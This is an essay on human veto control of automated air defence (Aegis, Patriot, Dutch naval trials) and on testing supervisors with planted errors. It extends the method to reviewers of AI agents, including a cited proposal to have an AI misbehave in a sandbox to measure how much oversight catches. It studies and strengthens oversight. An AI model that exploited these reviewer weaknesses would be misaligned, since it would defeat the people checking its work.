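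### The test with eight naval officers

Four warfare officers and four assistants from the Royal Netherlands Navy tested the Dutch system in a simulator. After a day of instruction and practice, each worked alone through scenarios of about 20 minutes, building a picture of the ship's surroundings and defending the ship against threats. Some scenarios were conventional warfare, and others were anti-smuggling patrols among civilian traffic, where a terrorist attack was possible. The officers worked both with and without adaptive automation.

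*Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* reports an overall efficiency effect of 60%, rising to 65% in the more complicated, asymmetrical scenarios, with no negative side effects. De Greef and Arciszewski list the performance measures as the number of tracks handled and the time taken to react to signals, so the 60% most likely describes how much work got done and how quickly. Some gain of this kind is expected when a computer takes over part of the work.

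None of the listed measures counts wrong engagements, so the result doesn't show whether adaptive automation made them more or less likely. The experiment was also too small to measure rare errors. Its design suggests about 16 runs with adaptive automation, and even if none of them had included a wrong engagement, the true rate could have been as high as one run in six.

In the runs without adaptive automation, officers left more tracks unidentified and responded more slowly during the smuggling scenarios, but they didn't rate their workload any higher. One said afterwards that he should have given the maximum rating for much of the time, because he hadn't finished the work. De Greef and Arciszewski think the officers kept their workload comfortable by watching a smaller area around the ship and accepting the risk. A supervisor who does this may not ask for help, which is an argument for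 letting the computer detect overload.

### Aegis

Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system for ships, has had automatic modes since the 1980s. Its radar can follow more than 100 targets, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System*. Its settings range from manual control to Auto-Special. In the semi-automatic settings between them, a person must still act before a missile launches. In Auto-Special, Aegis fires at tracks that match criteria the crew has entered, unless someone stops it.

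In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), former US deputy defense secretary Robert Work explains that the automatic modes of Aegis and Patriot are for raids too large for human operators to handle. He adds that both systems can return quickly to human control, which is especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby. More than two dozen militaries have close-in weapon systems, usually fast-firing guns for short-range defence, and Horowitz (2016) notes that many versions have an automatic mode alongside normal operation by a person.

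The crew exercises control mainly through doctrine, the Navy's term for a set of rules entered into the combat system. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for combat-system manuals, describes crews entering doctrine by hand to select and adjust automatic reactions to threats and surroundings. These rules concern the tactical situation, whereas the Dutch system can also react to the officer's state.

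Navies use a similar arrangement between people. *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto* attributes "command by veto" to the amount of information that naval commanders receive and the speed at which they must decide. But a human subordinate can realize that the orders no longer fit the situation and call the commander, while a machine alerts the commander only if its designers anticipated the problem.

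Switching modes can be a much bigger change than the modes' names suggest. In *Patriot Wars* (CNAS, 2017), Hawley describes a discontinuity between Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes. An officer who switches between them changes whether a person or the system makes the decision to fire.

The public record doesn't show how often Aegis crews use each mode or how many wrong shots each mode prevents. Armed Forces Journal points out that both Aegis and Patriot have been involved in wrongful engagements, and that people's failure to understand the automation may have contributed. The Vincennes, which shot down the Iranian airliner, was an Aegis ship. Work blames the shootdown on cognitive overload and thinks better automatic data processing might have prevented it. If he is right, a mode that leaves the decision to fire to people may still need a great deal of automation to inform them.

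### Who should change the mode?

Adaptive switching means the machine determines when to change the level of automation, while adaptable switching leaves this to the person. The US Air Force Research Laboratory compared the two on an image-analysis task in its simulator for supervising several drones.

In the first of these experiments, which Ruff and Calhoun summarize, the computer changed the level of automation for the image task based on the operator's performance on five types of task. Operators performed better than when the level stayed fixed, and they preferred the adaptive version. But the computer raised the level more often than it lowered it. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that the automation itself improved operators' performance at the high level, which made it harder for them to meet the conditions for lowering the level. The rule therefore tended to keep operators at a high level,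 where complacency is more likely.

The researchers then made it easier for the level of automation to go down than up. Operators again did the image task faster and more accurately than with a fixed level, and they spent more time at lower levels. The same principle would suit a weapon, where giving the machine more authority should require a stricter test than taking authority away.

The next experiment raised doubts about why adaptive switching had worked. In one group, the level followed performance under the new rule, while in the other it changed at set times. The two groups, with 12 people each, did not differ significantly, so the earlier gains may have come partly from the changes themselves, which could have kept people alert. But with groups this small, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was very large, about 1.2 standard deviations. The computer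 also changed the level more often in the performance group, which could have affected the result. The experiment therefore leaves open whether measuring the operator adds anything.

Wider evidence on adaptive automation is favourable but doesn't settle this point. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined experiments from 2000 to 2025 and found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance. It also identified risks, including loss of trust and narrowed attention, which arise mainly when switching depends on performance and is badly timed or hard for the user to see.

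#### Letting the operator choose

In another Air Force experiment, operators could change the level for the image task whenever they liked. They were slightly better at noticing changes elsewhere than under adaptive switching, but took slightly longer over the images. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that choosing the level kept operators more involved but gave them extra work.

Operators' choices also depended strongly on personality. Highly extraverted participants chose the highest level, at which the computer acted on its recommendation unless they vetoed it. Less extraverted participants chose a middle level that required their consent. If operators of a weapon system had the same choice, a recommended shot that got no response could go ahead on one shift but not on the next because a different person was on duty. The experiment involved images, not weapons, and trained crews might choose more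 uniformly. Even so, the commander should decide whether a dangerous action goes ahead when the operator doesn't respond, and let individual operators choose a more cautious setting.

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that operators who could choose how much the automation explained were no more accurate than those with a fixed setting. De Greef and Arciszewski point out that an overloaded operator may also be too busy to change the mode.

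### Losing track of the mode

The more often a system changes modes, the easier it is for people to make a mode error, which means acting on a mistaken belief about which mode is active. The "ready" order that led a Patriot battery to shoot down the F/A-18 is a clear example, if Hawley's account is right.

Mixing levels of automation can cause mode errors even when the levels stay fixed. In the Air Force simulator, assigning photography jobs and rerouting the drones were linked steps, each with either low or high automation. Operators finished both steps faster when the levels matched. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a heavier workload, performance on several tasks was again better with matching levels. Ruff and Calhoun interpret these results as evidence of mode errors, and warn that fine adjustments to automation could cancel out its benefits.

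The Dutch approach can give an officer more settings than anyone could remember. The busiest scenario in one Dutch experiment had 34 tracks, so with five tasks for each track, an officer could face 170 separate settings. The officer would have to rely on the display or on simple rules.

Switching a task between manual and automatic control also takes effort. In *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, Rowan (2023) ran three experiments with 40 participants each and found that workload stayed raised for a time after a switch. A computer that switches modes to relieve an overloaded supervisor could therefore add to the load at first. USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, recommends that automation keep pilots informed of what it is doing and will do next, particularly during handovers.

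Labels can also mislead people. Van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) designed modes for supervising uncrewed naval boats in *Designing by Degree*. In their "human-approved execution" mode, the system acts when a person approves or when a visible countdown expires. A supervisor who took the name literally would expect the system to wait for approval, even though it acts without a response once the countdown ends. A label such as "acts in 20 seconds unless cancelled" would prevent this misunderstanding.

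The rest of van Tuijn and colleagues' design sensibly lets routine manoeuvres run automatically and lets designers lock sensitive actions so that nobody can switch them to the fully automatic mode during a mission. The naval experts who tried the first two versions preferred different levels in different situations, so the researchers combined them. They consulted only four experts in total, and they list mode confusion as a drawback and describe the design as a concept.

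Mixing levels is probably safer between types of target than within a single job. The Air Force operators struggled when two consecutive steps worked differently, which is a reason to keep the same arrangement from the first alert to the shot for any one type of target. It isn't direct evidence against treating missiles and aircraft differently.

### A mode table for an air-defence post

The table below is an illustration, not a fielded design. It sets out in advance what a small air-defence post would do if the supervisor didn't answer.

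| Computer's classification | If nobody answers | Time to answer | Who may raise the machine's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortar round or short-range rocket | Fire | None | Nobody, as it is already at the maximum; the post commander turns the system on |
| Ballistic missile, launch also detected by satellite | Fire | 20 seconds | Post commander, who may cut the window to 10 seconds during a raid |
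| Ballistic missile, seen only by radar | Hold | 20 seconds, then a second supervisor | Post commander, for 30 minutes after a launch warning |
| Anti-radiation missile | Hold | 20 seconds, then a second supervisor | Battalion headquarters, after checking for friendly flights |
| Aircraft | Hold | No limit | Nobody |

Anyone at the post could lower the machine's authority immediately. A raised setting would expire unless the person who authorized it renewed it. The crew would be warned before it expired so that they didn't keep expecting automatic fire. Every announcement would include what the machine will do if the supervisor doesn't respond, because a supervisor under attack shouldn't have to remember the table.

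By default, the system fires on silence only where a delay is likely to be worse than an error, in line with the comparison described earlier. The commander should also know that a shorter window causes more supervisors to run out of time. In the earlier illustrative model, cutting it from 20 seconds to 10 raises their share from 2% to 20%. A cut during a raid would also come when several reviews were likely to overlap.

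The second row requires a satellite because another radar may not be an independent check, as the F/A-18 case suggests. Under this table, the false track in that case would have led to a hold, unless a commander had already raised the setting.

The mode table would not have saved the Tornado, because the crew probably approved that shot. The table determines only what happens when the crew doesn't respond, and it still depends on the computer assigning the target to the right row.

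### Setting limits before the engagement

In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, management professor Michael Santoro argues for putting most human control even earlier, in the design of the weapon and the decision to use it. He says people under pressure can't reliably correct an algorithm's individual decisions, because they are tired and stressed, differ from one another, and may have no more information than the machine. He would therefore have commanders decide beforehand how to balance missed threats against harm to civilians. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong, such as an unusual pattern of engagements.

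The US military has long used limits of this kind. Work describes limits on the class of target a weapon may attack, where it may search, and for how long. CAPTOR, a deep-water mine from 1979, released a torpedo only when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. It did not respond to surface ships, there were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. These limits made a veto largely unnecessary.

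The same approach was less reassuring for the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a flying weapon that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially over larger areas and longer flights. A simple calculation shows why area matters. If a weapon comes across *n* harmless objects that resemble its target and has a chance *e* of mistaking each one, its chance of at least one mistake is

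*1 − (1 − e)^n*

Suppose there is one such object for every two square miles and the weapon misidentifies 1% of them. Over 62 square miles it would meet 31 objects and have a 27% chance of making at least one mistake. Over 10 square miles it would meet 5, and the chance would fall to 5%. A commander can reduce the area hours before the attack, without relying on anyone to notice an error in seconds.

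Preset limits can't cover everything that might enter a system's operating area. A school bus may take an unusual road, or a friendly unit may move without reporting it. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, argue that when a system acts within preset constraints, people have less influence at the moment it matters most. They would adjust the machine's autonomy to the mission and the risk, with more human involvement in high-risk cases and more autonomy when time is short. Their rule gives no clear answer for a missile attack near friendly aircraft, where the risk is high and time is short.

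Santoro asks why a person under extreme pressure should do better in an unforeseen situation than a model trained on a great deal of data. His argument is strongest when the person and the machine have the same information, as when a supervisor sees only the computer's symbol on a screen. It is weaker when the supervisor has information the machine lacks, such as which targets headquarters had withdrawn in the MIT drone simulator. A person can also recognize that a situation is strange and hold fire without classifying it correctly, although holding fire can be deadly if the threat is real.

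Santoro proposes watching for patterns instead of overriding individual decisions, but this works poorly when a weapon seldom fires. Patriot's few engagements in 2003 were enough to suggest a serious problem, but three airmen had died by then. A veto on single shots therefore remains useful where the supervisor has independent information and enough time to use it. Where either is missing, tighter limits on targets, area and duration are likely to prevent more errors than a veto.

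Limits set in advance suit AI agents better than weapons because an agent's owner controls more of its surroundings. A company can restrict a coding agent to one folder, withhold passwords to live systems, and end its access after an hour. The agent could edit files freely within those limits but would still need approval to delete data or send messages. *Adapt and Overcome* reports on a survey of 103 people about AI teammates that respond to incidents. It suggests giving such agents more autonomy in predictable phases of work that follow formal procedures. The participants judged written scenarios, so their answers are evidence of what people would accept but don't show whether the added autonomy works in practice.

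Even an agent confined to one folder can do harm that its owner didn't foresee. If a colleague has saved the only copy of a contract there, the agent can delete it without breaking any rule, and only someone who knows about the contract would have reason to stop it.

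## How can one test whether a veto is real?

A veto is real only if supervisors behave differently when the action is wrong, so a tester has to present some wrong actions and see whether supervisors cancel them.

The number of vetoes proves very little, since it will be zero whether the machine is perfect or the supervisor is absent. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes an early warning from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The ICO warned that the law might treat decisions as fully automated if reviewers routinely agreed with an AI system and couldn't show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs.

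A high veto rate isn't proof of good supervision either, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out. Someone who cancels every tenth action without looking still lets 90% of the wrong ones through. A better measure compares two rates:

*effect of supervision = share of wrong actions cancelled − share of right actions cancelled*

The person who cancels every tenth action cancels 10% of wrong actions and 10% of right ones, so the difference is zero. The supervisor in the earlier example cancelled 80% of wrong actions and 5% of right ones, so the difference is 75 percentage points.

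The clearest test compares how often operators cancel the same action when it is right and when it is wrong. In the MIT drone simulator, a tester could show half the operators an attack on a listed target, and the other half the same attack after headquarters had taken the target off the list. If both groups cancelled equally often, their vetoes would not depend on whether the attack was right.

### Running the test

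1. Prepare realistic wrong actions, based on past accidents and near misses. Experts should confirm beforehand that each one is wrong and that the supervisor has access to the evidence against it.
2. Scatter them among many right actions, at unpredictable times, including late in a shift.
3. Give supervisors their normal workload and other duties, the real veto window, and the real display and command delays.
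4. Record whether they cancel each planted error in time, too late or never. Keep each case on the screen after its window closes, so that late cancellations show up. Count the false vetoes too.
5. Repeat the test with shorter windows and more simultaneous actions until the catch rate collapses.

Realistic errors are hard to write. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a similar test for AI systems that review psychology papers, with ten errors planted in each of ten papers. The AI models found the first set too easily for the test to be useful. Making the errors harder to find required deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. A veto test should also include errors of omission, like the altitude limits that disappeared from the Boeing 757's flight computer.

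The workload in a test matters as much as the errors. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a reviewer who receives five requests a day with one who receives 500 and is clicking "approve" out of habit by the three-hundredth. The paper models this fatigue rather than measuring it in people, but a tester should still avoid using a trial at five requests a day to judge a veto that must work at 500.

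Late cancellations help to explain a poor result. Suppose supervisors would recognize 90% of planted errors if they had unlimited time, and their speed follows the illustrative model used earlier, with a median of 6 seconds. On average, 30 planted errors would turn out like this:

| Veto window | Cancelled in time | Cancelled too late | Never cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 26 | 1 | 3 |
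| 10 seconds | 22 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 seconds | 10 | 17 | 3 |
| 3 seconds | 3 | 24 | 3 |

With a 5-second window, 20 wrong actions go ahead, but the supervisors recognize 17 of them after the deadline, so a longer window would help. If they had never recognized those 17, the designer would need to improve the display, the evidence or the training instead. Real supervisors would hurry as the window shrank, so they would probably cancel more errors in time than the table shows, but also make more bad judgements.

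### What 30 planted errors can prove

A supervisor who catches all 30 planted errors may still miss some real ones. If the true chance of catching each error is *p*, the chance of catching *n* in a row is *p^n*. Setting this to 5% gives the one-sided 95% lower bound on the catch rate, which is the lowest rate that remains reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

*lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)*

For 30 errors, the bound is about 90%. Misses lower it quickly.

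| Planted errors | Caught | Catch rate in the test | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 100% | 37% |
| 30 | 30 | 100% | 90% |
| 30 | 27 | 90% | 76% |
| 59 | 59 | 100% | 95% |
| 299 | 299 | 100% | 99% |

The top row matters when a tester divides the errors among a crew. If ten supervisors each catch three out of three, the group scores well, but the test gives little evidence about any one of them.

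Thirty errors for each combination of window and workload are enough to detect a collapse in the catch rate, but not a modest decline. Distinguishing a catch rate of 90% from one of 80% takes about 200 errors per combination, by the same calculation that showed the MIT drone experiment was too small.

The formula also assumes that the planted errors are a fair sample of the real ones and that each catch is independent of the others. A crew could catch all 30 planted errors and still miss every error of a kind the testers did not plant.

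### Errors that are too frequent

Planting errors more often makes a test quicker but less realistic, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, measured the effect on working radiologists. Over nine months, they added 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, which raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The hospital's 14 radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers.

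Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single laboratory session of about three hours. Half the cases had cancer, and the radiologists missed only 12% of those. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed in normal work.

The radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was an experiment, so the frequency of cancer may not explain the whole difference. But a hospital that relied on the session alone would have estimated its catch rate at 88%, when it was 70% in normal work.

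A test with a realistic error rate takes a long time. Planting 30 errors at a rate of 1% requires 3,000 actions, or about 33 hours of supervision if an action arrives every 40 seconds. At a rate of 50%, the test would take 40 minutes but reveal little about ordinary service.

Planted errors can also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) tested in the laboratory whether inserting extra cases would help people find more tumours than having two people read each image. The inserted cases changed how much evidence people required before reporting a tumour, but the study found no convincing evidence that they became better at telling tumours from healthy tissue. If regular tests similarly make supervisors more willing to cancel, they may catch a smaller share of errors when the tests stop.

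### Planted threats in airport baggage

Airports already plant errors in the daily work of their security staff. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports a threat, the system immediately reveals whether it was planted. If it was, the screener has to examine the bag again without the inserted image, in case the bag contains a real threat. The idea is older than airport security. *One year later* quotes the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who in 1964 discussed a similar suggestion for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

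*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The system planted an image in 2.9% of bags. The paper compared the screeners' scores with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items through the checkpoint.

In the covert tests, screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the smuggled item. But screeners found only 79% of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for planted images. The planted-image score is therefore better for comparing screeners, or tracking them over time, than for predicting how many real threats they will catch.

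One screener's score is also unreliable until it covers many images. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took 214 images on average. The number of images needed rose over the four years as average scores approached 90%, because a test that nearly everyone passes can't distinguish good screeners from excellent ones. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when this happens.

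Some planted threats are easy to spot because they look fake, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 screeners examined 600 images from an airport, each prepared with and without the planted threat. About one image in six looked artificial. Correcting this would raise the share of missed threats at the airport only slightly, from 11.7% to 12.8%.

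Where the system places the threat matters much more. Leaving out the simplest bags lowered the detection rate by about 10 percentage points, and a terrorist would probably choose a cluttered bag. When a coding agent proposes a plain command to delete a database, the danger is as easy to spot as a gun in an empty tray. Few testers in Anthropic's experiment refused even a clearly dangerous command, and presumably fewer would refuse one buried in a long script.

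A veto test should count false alarms separately from correct rejections. The airport system recorded only the total number of rejected bags, which combined false alarms with real problems such as oversized liquids, so a screener could have raised their score by rejecting more bags. Baggage screening is also more active than supervising with a veto, because screeners are supposed to inspect every image, while a supervisor can let the veto window expire without looking.

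### Signs to watch in service

Between tests, the system's logs can show where supervision may be failing. Under management by exception, a supervisor who agrees with an action presses nothing, so there is no response time to record. The designer has to log something else, such as whether the supervisor opened the current target list, or add a "checked" button that doesn't affect the countdown.

| Sign | Possible problem | Innocent explanation |
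|---|---|---|
| Supervisor spends less time on the evidence than it takes to read | Approval out of habit | Supervisor already knew the case |
| Cancellations arrive after the deadline | Window too short, or alert noticed late | Slow command link |
| Response times are the same for easy and hard cases | Little real checking | Cases differ less than the designer thinks |
| Vetoes become rarer over months | Complacency | Machine has improved |
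| Few vetoes later turn out to be right | Supervisor can't tell right from wrong | Errors are rare, so even a good supervisor's vetoes are mostly false |

Each sign has an innocent explanation, so it is a reason to investigate, and planted errors can then help settle the question. Logs should also show whether the machine stopped after each cancellation. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends checking afterwards whether reviewers were able to change the outcome.

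Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose several such measures for people who oversee AI agents. They would track whether review time stays flat as the agent's work becomes more complex, and whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. They would also plant known errors in the agent's output. Reviewers who missed one would get a break, a different task or retraining.

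Critics warn that testing supervisors is workplace surveillance, and that a measure can stop being useful once people know they are judged by it. For example, a supervisor judged on reading time can open the right page and look away. Planted errors are harder to game, provided the score also penalizes false vetoes.

Supervisors' confidence is a poor sign that they are catching errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing hidden defects. They had run generic checks that weren't designed to expose those defects.

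*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of AI agents in which people missed small errors with large effects. A new display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. An organization that measured only speed and satisfaction would have counted the display as a success.

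### Frameworks for assessing oversight

Many recent frameworks describe what a supervisor needs, but they offer little evidence about whether supervisors who meet those needs catch more errors. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) summarizes one that requires the supervisor to have the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, enough self-control to do the job, and suitable intentions. These conditions help explain why a supervisor failed a test, but someone could appear to meet all four and still miss most wrong actions.

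In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) provide a template for documenting who monitors a system, what information they see, and how they can intervene. They filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automatic insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, this revealed that two official overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other. Filling in the template can expose gaps like this, but it doesn't measure how many errors operators detect.

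Regulators have moved closer to a behavioural test. In *Human review*, part of its advice on auditing AI systems, the ICO suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an optional check that reviewers' input is meaningful. In *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document, the Dutch Data Protection Authority asks whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm and can contradict it.

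The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decisions about people, requires reviewers to be involved in every decision while they can still change it. It also tells organizations to keep a record of that involvement. A veto window that expired with no sign that anyone had looked at the decision would probably not meet this standard. The guidance covers decisions about matters such as benefits and loans, not weapons.

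In debates about weapons, people usually call this issue "meaningful human control", a term that has no universally accepted definition according to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025). A planted-error test doesn't need one, because governments that disagree about what makes control meaningful could still agree that a crew who missed 25 of 30 planted errors didn't have it.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes testing a whole organization's oversight by instructing an AI system to misbehave in a sandbox, a closed copy of the working environment. The test would count how many of the system's harmful actions the oversight catches. The paper rates the feasibility as low to moderate. The count would include catches by monitoring software as well as by people, so it could be high even if the people added nothing.

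Of the methods described here, planted threat images and planted X-rays are best supported by evidence from professionals doing their normal work. No published study appears to have tested a weapon crew with a veto in this way.

### Testing weapon crews without live targets

Testers should not plant false targets in any weapon system that is able to fire. An airport screener who misses a planted gun does no harm, because the gun exists only on the screen, but if a crew misses a planted target under default-to-execute, the weapon fires unless a separate safeguard blocks the launch. That safeguard could fail, or somebody could misunderstand its state, as the director in the F/A-18 case apparently misunderstood the "ready" order. A false track could also spread to other batteries or distract the crew from a real missile.

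A simulator avoids these dangers, and replaying recorded data can make the test more realistic. The tester takes radar recordings from ordinary duty, changes the computer's classification of one friendly aircraft, and shows the result on a console with no connection to the launchers. To recreate the Tornado case, the tester would make the aircraft appear as an anti-radiation missile and remove its IFF reply. Other staff would have to play headquarters and the neighbouring batteries to answer the crew's questions.

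Crews in a simulator know they might be facing a test, and may watch more closely than they would on duty. Full-length shifts, most without planted errors, would reduce this problem but not remove it. A good score is therefore weaker evidence than a bad one. A crew that fails to catch wrong targets when it is rested, expecting a test and in no danger is unlikely to do better in combat.

Testing the supervisors of AI agents during real work is easier. The system can insert a harmful-looking command and discard it whatever the user decides. The command can also point to a decoy folder in case the system fails to discard it. Evans and colleagues similarly kept their planted X-rays out of the hospital's official results. Their radiologists had agreed to take part without knowing which cases were planted, and a company could ask its programmers for the same consent.
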